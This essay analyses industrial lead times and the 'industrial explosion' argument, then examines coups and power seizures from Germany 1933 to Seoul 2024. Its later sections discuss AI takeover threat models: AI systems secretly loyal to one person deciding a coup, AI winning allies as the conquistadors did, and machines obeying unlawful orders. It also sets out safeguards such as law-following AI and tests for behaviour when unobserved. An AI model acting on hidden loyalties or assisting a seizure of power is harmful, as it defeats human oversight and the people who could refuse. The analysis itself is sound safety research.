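Before the pandemic, large transformers usually took 7 to 14 months, according to Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026). *Making the connection* (2025), by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports average waits of 128 weeks for transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear, based on a mid-2025 survey. If the work itself takes no longer than it used to, at least half of today's wait for a transformer is queueing. The average wait for a gas turbine was about two years in 2021, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026), so the same comparison suggests that about three of today's five years are queueing. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power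 Research Institute (EPRI) wrote in March 2026 that a turbine ordered then would start running in 2031 on average.

Patrick Tarver, a dealer, denies that there is a transformer shortage. He told POWER's *Transformers in 2026* that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He blames utilities' lists of approved suppliers, which keep alternative manufacturers from reaching decision-makers. Tarver profits from selling transformers, and POWER notes that his claim is hard to check and that utilities have legitimate reasons to be strict about standards and cybersecurity. But his delivery time is close to the pre-pandemic one, so some buyers could probably shorten their wait by a year by changing their own rules for approving suppliers.

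A single buyer can skip a queue in this way, or by paying more. All the buyers together can't, unless factories produce more.

Lead times for chips are harder to shorten. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, needs months of processing even when a factory gives an order priority. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Jones lists these machines among his examples of weak links. The time it takes to build a chip plant still depends partly on organisation. The chipmaker TSMC began construction in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, more than three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. The comparison is rough because the Japanese plant makes less advanced chips, but TSMC blamed a lack of skilled workers for part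 of the Arizona delay.

### Why suppliers hesitate to expand

Suppose a new production line costs $500m, earns $150m a year during a shortage and $30m a year afterwards. If the shortage ends two years after the line opens, the line earns $540m over ten years, which is not enough to cover its cost plus interest. If the shortage lasts five years, it earns $900m. The line also takes years to build, so its owner has to guess demand well into the next decade.

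Turbine makers have misjudged demand before. General Electric more than tripled its capacity for heavy-duty turbines during a boom around 2000, according to POWER's *The Clock Is Ticking on 7FA Gas Turbine Rotors*. Orders collapsed a few years later. In January 2025, turbine makers' shares fell when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that reportedly used 40% less energy per task. An analyst quoted in pv magazine USA's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) said manufacturers were getting more out of existing plants but were "hesitant to take the risk" of building new ones. The Korean company Doosan plans to increase its output from eight large turbines a year to twelve by 2028. It worries that rivals' new capacity will arrive at about the same time and lower prices, according to Kim's *가스터빈 주문 밀려드는데…두산, 연 12기로 충분할까* (2026).

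Suppliers also profit from scarcity. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that their margins on power transformers have quadrupled.

Enough orders can persuade a manufacturer to expand. In early 2025 the head of GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, said 20 gigawatts a year was about the right capacity, in an earnings call quoted in Nieboer's *Gas Turbines Are Getting Hard to Find*. By December 2026 the company was expanding toward 30 gigawatts a year by 2030 and did not rule out more, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). It was already selling slots for 2032, and SoftBank had paid more than half the price of nearly eight gigawatts of equipment for one site. A buyer with enough cash can therefore remove a manufacturer's fear of a glut by paying in advance, as the US government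 did for vaccines.

Spending takes longer to ease shortages of skills and shortages among the suppliers' own suppliers. POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix* cites two EPRI experts who said that only a few companies can forge large rotors and that many of them already supply several turbine makers. Some turbines have left the factory without rotors or blades, which crews installed later on site.

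As a newcomer, the repair company MD&A needed a decade to learn to make rotor parts for two common General Electric turbines, according to POWER's *MD&A Positions Itself as Alternative Source*. Its engineers bought and scanned turbines that had never run, but the scans did not show how the makers had coated or hardened each surface, and it took experienced people to recognise this. The company then had to search the world for firms able to forge and machine the alloys. AI could probably have shortened the search and the drawing work, but each new supplier would still have had to make trial parts and pass inspection.

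### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. The US imported about $170m worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of 1% of US GDP.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his broadest tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. Officials issued licences slowly. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week. In June, China agreed in a deal with the US to speed up licences, and the US soon lifted some of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software.

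On 9 October, China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence even to trade among themselves in products where Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He and Xi then agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year on 7 November. In return, the US reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The US also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%.

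The April licences stayed in force, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports. Rare-earth exports rose by 75% between September and October 2025 after three months of decline, but the suspension cannot explain the rise because it came later. In November 2026, China extended the pause on the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US is on hold until 27 January, but sales to American military users remain banned, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

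The United States has the leading AI companies and a larger economy than China, yet it had to bargain with China over rare earths, a tiny share of its imports. Spending more could not quickly replace those imports, because refineries and magnet plants take years to build and investors remembered what happened to Molycorp. After China restricted exports in 2010, that American company rebuilt a mine and refinery in California, then went bankrupt in 2015 when prices fell. In July 2025 the US defence department guaranteed the mine's current owner a minimum price for ten years and promised that everything made at a new magnet plant would have buyers. These guarantees address the fear of a glut, but the plant is not due to open until 2028.

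### Willow Run

The American conversion to war production is the standard example of lead times being shortened. Ford broke ground on the Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941 and finished its first complete bomber 17 months later, in September 1942. The plant had built only 56 bombers by the end of that year, but in 1944 it was making more than 400 a month.

Ford's bomber factory took about three years to go from bare ground to full-rate production, and more than half of that time came after it had started producing. Workers at Consolidated, which designed the bomber, fitted many parts by hand, so the company's drawings did not fully match the aircraft and Ford had to redraw them for mass production. Ford also made expensive steel dies to stamp the parts, and the army kept changing the design. Thousands of workers quit because they had nowhere nearby to live.

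The government removed most of the organisational obstacles. It paid for the plant and bought every bomber, so Ford did not risk being left with unsold aircraft. In February 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed workers, metal and machine tools. AI could perhaps have corrected the drawings in weeks and planned around the design changes, but it would not have housed the workers. Willow Run suggests that a determined state can eliminate almost all waiting for permission and money and still need years to reach full output of a complicated product.

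### The first Memphis cluster

Elon Musk's company xAI says it built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. The example above allows about the same time, four months, for installation and testing alone, but xAI had found ways to skip or postpone nearly every other step.

xAI put its cluster in an empty factory, which avoided most of the construction. It got some chips early because Musk had Nvidia send xAI and his social network X thousands that Tesla had reserved. The local grid could supply only about 8 megawatts at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and began running them without an air pollution permit. County officials held that turbines staying less than a year did not need one. The regional power authority approved a 150-megawatt connection in November 2024, after the cluster was already in use.

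Disputes came later. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines on the site in aerial photographs from spring 2025, while xAI had applied for a permit for 15. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the air was already polluted, objected, and in June the civil rights organisation NAACP said it intended to sue. The county granted the permit for 15 turbines in July, about a year after the cluster began training models.

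Much of this speed is hard to repeat. Few cities have a suitable empty factory, and diverting chips to one company leaves another short. Mobile turbines also became scarce, and some data centre builders now buy refurbished jet engines. But xAI kept its head start after the regulator's late decision, so other developers have a reason to try the same thing.

### The industrial explosion argument

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The industrial explosion* that advanced AI would transform factories as well as software. They describe three stages. In the first, AI takes over office work, which frees more people for physical jobs, and directs each worker with expert instructions. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories, and the whole stock doubles about once a year with present-day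 physical technology. The third relies on machines that assemble things atom by atom, which might eventually double in days or weeks.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. At that rate, output grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set.

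Lead times can slow such growth a great deal. Let g be the yearly rate at which machines can produce more machines, and L the number of years between starting a new machine and having it at work. The machines arriving today come from the smaller stock that existed L years ago, so steady growth at rate r has to satisfy

r = g·e^(−rL)

The table takes machines that would double every year if new ones worked immediately, and compares them with machines ten times as productive:

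| Lead time | Doubling time | Doubling time, ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 5.5 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 8.5 months |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 16 months |

With a five-year lead time, making the machines ten times as productive only cuts the doubling time from 3.1 years to 16 months. Weekly doubling would require lead times of days or weeks for nearly every essential part. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that AI would shorten lead times too, and much of today's wait is time spent in a queue. But if all customers' orders double each year, queues form wherever a supplier expands more slowly than its customers.

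Wartime aircraft production is encouraging for the first stage. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year for four years. Most of their workers were inexperienced and followed engineers' instructions. However, the aircraft industry took workers and aluminium from the rest of the economy, and the economy's total output grew by only about three quarters. Increasing production of one product tenfold is therefore much easier than increasing all production tenfold.

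Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle at first, because AI cannot pass on skills that nobody has recorded. It might learn them by watching thousands of workers through cameras. It could then copy them to every robot, whereas MD&A had to train or find each expert separately. How long the learning would take is unknown.

Lead times for materials may be harder to shorten. S&P Global found that 127 mines had taken almost 16 years on average from discovery to production. Exploration, financing and permits account for much of that time, so a government that wanted to move quickly could reduce it. Building the mine and its refinery would still take several years, unless robots greatly sped up construction. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion. Such governments probably would have one if permits and local consent were the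 main limits, but it would be much smaller if the limits were ore and skill.

### Lead times to watch

A shorter wait for equipment will not by itself show that AI has sped up supply chains. Wood Mackenzie already expects turbine lead times to start falling by 2027, and the US shortage of step-up transformers for power plants to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030. Ordinary investment and weaker demand would be enough to explain both declines.

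The time from breaking ground on a factory to full output is a better measure than lead time, which also falls when the queue of orders shortens. Hitachi Energy plans to open a large transformer plant in Virginia in 2028, about three years after announcing it. If similar plants begun in 2028 reached full output in one year, AI or robots might well be removing physical delays. How long a new supplier of rotor forgings takes to qualify would be a test of whether AI can replace scarce experience. For rare earths, the useful measure is how many months American manufacturers could keep working if China stopped all magnet exports.

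The industrial explosion should also be visible in robot sales. Factories worldwide installed between 500,000 and 560,000 industrial robots each year from 2021 to 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, annual installations would have to double about every year, and keep doubling after the easiest jobs had been automated.

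## Seizing power: whether an actor can do without other people's cooperation

If robots could build more robots, a ruler with enough of them would need fewer soldiers, officials and workers. How much this would free the ruler depends on why institutions restrain rulers now. Machines that follow the rules would preserve the restraint if it comes from the rules themselves. But if rules work only because rulers need many people to cooperate and some of them refuse, replacing those people would remove the restraint.

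### Backing the side that will win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh thinks coups are coordination problems. Officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Earlier writers had treated coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice of side.

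Suppose an officer loses 10 units if he joins a coup that fails, because he faces prison or worse, and 5 if he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, because his career ends. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he expects to lose 10(1 − p) by joining and 5p by staying loyal, so he joins if p is above two thirds. If he mildly prefers the government, and so loses a further 1 by helping to overthrow it, the threshold rises only to 73%. But if that further loss is 5 or more, he never joins.

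The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to join can decide whether a group acts. Suppose one of ten commanders will join a coup unprompted, a second will join after seeing one other join, a third after seeing two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up joining. If the second commander waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first and the coup fails, although the other nine are as willing as before. Public statements therefore matter a great deal. Each officer who hears one knows that the others have heard it too, as Singh explained in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019).

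Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh underrates conviction, partly because his data begin in 1950. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders seemed to be leaning toward supporting them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Few officers would defy a ruler they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station and announced they were in control, but crowds surrounded their tanks and every major opposition party condemned them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that plotters may be able to convincingly claim support only when a government has already lost its legitimacy.

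The two accounts are more compatible than they look. In the example, a mild preference hardly changes an officer's decision, but a strong one determines it. If everybody knows that officers have strong convictions, this also changes what each officer expects the others to do.

### Germany, Moscow and Seoul

In each of these three cases, leaders who already held high office used emergency powers and expected the police and army to back them.

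| | Germany, 1933 | Moscow, 1991 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 52 days | 3 days | 6 hours |
| Whose cooperation the leaders needed | President, police, state governments, smaller parties | Soldiers in Moscow, the republics' governments | Soldiers, police |
| Who refused | Social Democrats | Russia's president, crowds, some commanders | Legislators, crowds, some soldiers and commanders |
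| Outcome | Dictatorship | Collapse of the coup | President removed and imprisoned |

President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After the fire at the Reichstag, the German parliament, a decree of 28 February suspended basic rights. On 5 March the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and their coalition partner 8%, according to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*. State governments gave in one by one to threats and ultimatums, and Bavaria's was the last to fall, on 10 March, according to teaching notes from the University of Oregon.

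The Enabling Act of 23 March let the government make laws without parliament, even laws that conflicted with the constitution. It needed two thirds of the votes and passed by 444 to 94. All 81 Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or in exile, and some Social Democrats were also missing. But 444 was more than two thirds of all 647 seats, so the act would have passed even if every absent deputy had voted against it. The absences did make the act harder to defeat, because they raised the number of deputies who would have had to switch from yes to no from 13 to 86, more than the Catholic Centre Party could supply alone.

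In *Abdication and political collapse*, published by Politika, the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff tests three common explanations for why the Centre Party voted for the bill. Fear cannot fully explain it, because the Social Democrats were in more danger and still voted no. Deception is also unconvincing, because Centre leaders had warned publicly that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power. The deputies did not simply sympathise with the Nazis either, since many of them agonised over the vote, and the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning privately called the bill monstrous. Singh's theory suggests another explanation, that a deputy who expected everyone else to give in had little to gain by refusing alone. This fits the deputies' hesitation, though it is hard to prove what they expected.

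The leaders of the Moscow coup started in a much stronger position. On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that it had taken power, while its men held President Gorbachev in Crimea. The Strategy Bridge notes that the top military officers supported the coup, though the air force commander was one exception. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic two months earlier, publicly denounced it, and crowds gathered to protect the Russian parliament. Singh argues that Yeltsin's side convinced people that the committee was losing the army. The committee's members came to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled an attack on the parliament and withdrew the soldiers on 21 August.

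South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Troops entered the National Assembly building, but by about 1 a.m. 190 of its 300 members had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, which required 151 votes. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have lawmakers dragged out of the chamber and that he had not passed the order on. Yoon agreed to end martial law before dawn.

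South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December 2024 by 204 votes to 85, and 12 members of his own party voted in favour, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. The Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none in April 2025, four months after he declared martial law. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection because he had used troops to try to paralyse the legislature (Koo, in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). An appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

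Yoon also needed a reaction from a foreign state. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that in another case, in December 2026, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for drone flights into North Korea meant to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law. North Korea threatened retaliation but did not attack.

### The same rule with different results

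The German constitution contained nearly the same safeguard as the Korean one. Parliament could demand an end to emergency measures, and the president then had to lift them. But Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag before the decree of 28 February, and after the election the government's parties held a majority, so the opposition lacked the votes to use the rule.

In Seoul, the rule was clear enough that legislators knew what to do without consulting each other. Each could guess that the others were also heading for the chamber, and soldiers could see that a vote would soon settle whose orders were lawful. Rules therefore restrain rulers largely by determining whose agreement they need and by giving people an obvious occasion to refuse.

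The timing also helped Hitler. Over 52 days he asked different people for one concession at a time, most of them lawful in form, and after each one, anyone thinking of refusing the next could expect less support. The leaders in Moscow and Seoul asked soldiers to act against unarmed crowds and elected politicians all at once. A soldier there could see other people refusing, and he would have been personally responsible for any violence he committed.

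Hitler also had a party militia, which the Soviet committee and Yoon lacked. South Koreans lived under military rule until the 1980s. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* quotes a former correspondent who credits their immediate mass reaction. Three cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

### What the conquistadors needed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, thinks a small but more capable group can take over a much larger society. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he argues that a conqueror doesn't need more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo attributes their success mainly to better technology and strategy.

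One objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish victory over the Aztecs. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, killed the ruler and broke the chain of command. Kokotajlo replies that disease was not essential, because Afonso de Albuquerque captured major ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time without such help. But Albuquerque mostly took trading ports, which is much less than conquering an empire.

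Cortés also had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army at most. Many of the allies were old enemies of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending, and peoples who resented Inca rule joined him. Expeditions without such advantages could fail completely. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland in Florida with roughly 300 men, and only four of them survived.

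Kokotajlo has since read more of the history and says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion has not changed. His central claim still holds despite these objections, because a capable actor can be good at recruiting allies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled the people who had helped them. An AI system or its owner could similarly win over people who gain at first and lose later. But the conquests are poor evidence that a small group can do without cooperation, since Cortés depended on tens of thousands of people who could have refused to help him.

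The Spanish conquests were also slow. Cortés captured the Aztec capital more than two years after landing in Mexico, and the last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

### If machines did the work

Forethought argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on human soldiers and officials. If machines did that work in the three cases, some of the refusals would disappear and others would not:

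| Who refuses | With machines that obey the leader |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | The refusal disappears |
| Officials and guards | It mostly disappears |
| Legislators | They can still vote no, but only if they can meet |
| Courts | They can still rule, but may have nobody to enforce the ruling |
| Rival forces | They can still resist if somebody else controls them |
| Protesters and strikers | They can still gather, but their refusal costs the leader less |
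| Foreign states | They can still refuse recognition, trade and supplies |

Events in Moscow and Seoul would have changed the most. Yeltsin's speech and the crowds worked largely because soldiers could hear and see them. In Seoul, 40 fewer legislators in the chamber would have prevented the vote. People also had to carry out the later judgments. Yoon's guards blocked the investigators who came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, but most of them stood aside when the investigators returned on 15 January.

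Machines would have changed the German vote less, because Hitler already had the police and needed signatures and votes, which machines could not have supplied. They would have helped him more afterwards, when his government needed people to run the country. But refusing to work restrains only a leader who wants the work done, so USAID's staff could not have saved their agency in 2025 by going on strike.

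Strikes can put great pressure on a new ruler who needs a functioning state. In March 1920, plotters took over government buildings in Berlin, but many officials refused to follow their orders and a general strike stopped most of the city's services. The coup collapsed within five days. AI that could run ministries, power stations and railways would remove most of that pressure.

Foreign states would keep more of their influence than anyone else, at least while the machines depend on imported chips, magnets and spare parts. Forethought replies that a country far enough ahead in AI might come to dominate the others. That would require much more than a successful coup at home.

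A leader would not have to replace every soldier with a machine. In Granovetter's example, the coup failed because the second commander waited for two others to join. Adding one machine unit that always obeys gives him the second participant he needs, and then all ten human commanders join. Machines could therefore decide the outcome by changing what people expect, even while most of the army is human. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that 10% of AI systems would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

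### Machines that refuse

The same reasoning suggests a safeguard. If everyone knew that the machines would refuse unlawful orders, officers who wanted to refuse would know in advance that they were not alone.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) assesses this proposal. It looks for existing legal parallels, including one in Spain, and separately examines whether developers can build such agents. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them any official power.

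The difficult part is deciding what the law requires while it is still disputed. In Yoon's obstruction case, the lower court held that presidential aides were not exempt from carrying out an order to write press guidance containing false claims. The appeals court held that officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The two courts disagreed even after more than a year, so an AI system would struggle to get the answer right when the order was given.

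Following the law would also have given no protection in Germany after 23 March 1933, because the government could then make laws without parliament. Developers could add a few limits that apply regardless of what new statutes say, such as never stopping a legislature from meeting. But critics would reasonably object that nobody had elected the people who chose those limits.

Telling machines to do nothing when authorities disagree creates the situation Davidson describes, in which a small loyal group wins because nobody resists. Buying AI from several providers, another common proposal, can have the same weakness. Suppose each provider has an independent 5% chance of supplying systems with a secret loyalty. With one provider, the whole force has a 5% chance of being compromised. With three providers each supplying a third of the force, the chance that at least two are compromised is only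 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Three providers are therefore safer than one if the uncompromised systems, or human forces, would stop the compromised third, and more dangerous if they would stand aside.

When there are several providers, a government can also turn to another if one refuses. When Anthropic would not allow some military uses of its model in 2026, the US defence department set out to replace it. The safeguard works only if every provider has to meet the same minimum standard.

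### What would show who is right

Historians could add the coups before 1950 to Singh's data and record, for each attempt, how popular the government was and how soon a prominent person publicly refused to cooperate. If early refusals predicted failure even when governments were equally unpopular, expectations would matter as much as Singh thinks. If popularity explained nearly all the difference between success and failure, Orbach would be closer to the truth, and replacing soldiers with machines that have no convictions would be more worrying.

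Serving officers could also take part in exercises in which they receive an order of doubtful legality. Researchers would tell half of them that the automated units will refuse unlawful orders, and the other half that the units will obey whoever commands them. With 200 officers in each group, researchers could usually detect a rise in refusals from 50% to 64%. Such a rise would show that law-following machines add to resistance by making officers more likely to refuse, as well as by refusing orders themselves, although officers may behave differently when their careers are at stake.

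AI systems should be tested on real disputes over whether an order is lawful. Researchers could describe the situation in Seoul as it looked at 11 p.m. on 3 December 2024, shortly after the president declared martial law, mix it with emergencies in which the government acted lawfully, and count how often each system obeys an unlawful order or refuses a lawful one. They should repeat the test when the system has reason to believe nobody is watching. They should also check whether systems from different companies fail on the same cases, because using several providers adds no protection if their systems all make the same mistakes.

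The most direct measure would be the number of people who could still stop an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out. Legislatures could require armed forces and police to report that number for each major system they automate. If it fell from thousands to a handful, courts and legislatures would have much less power in practice, even if they kept all their formal powers.
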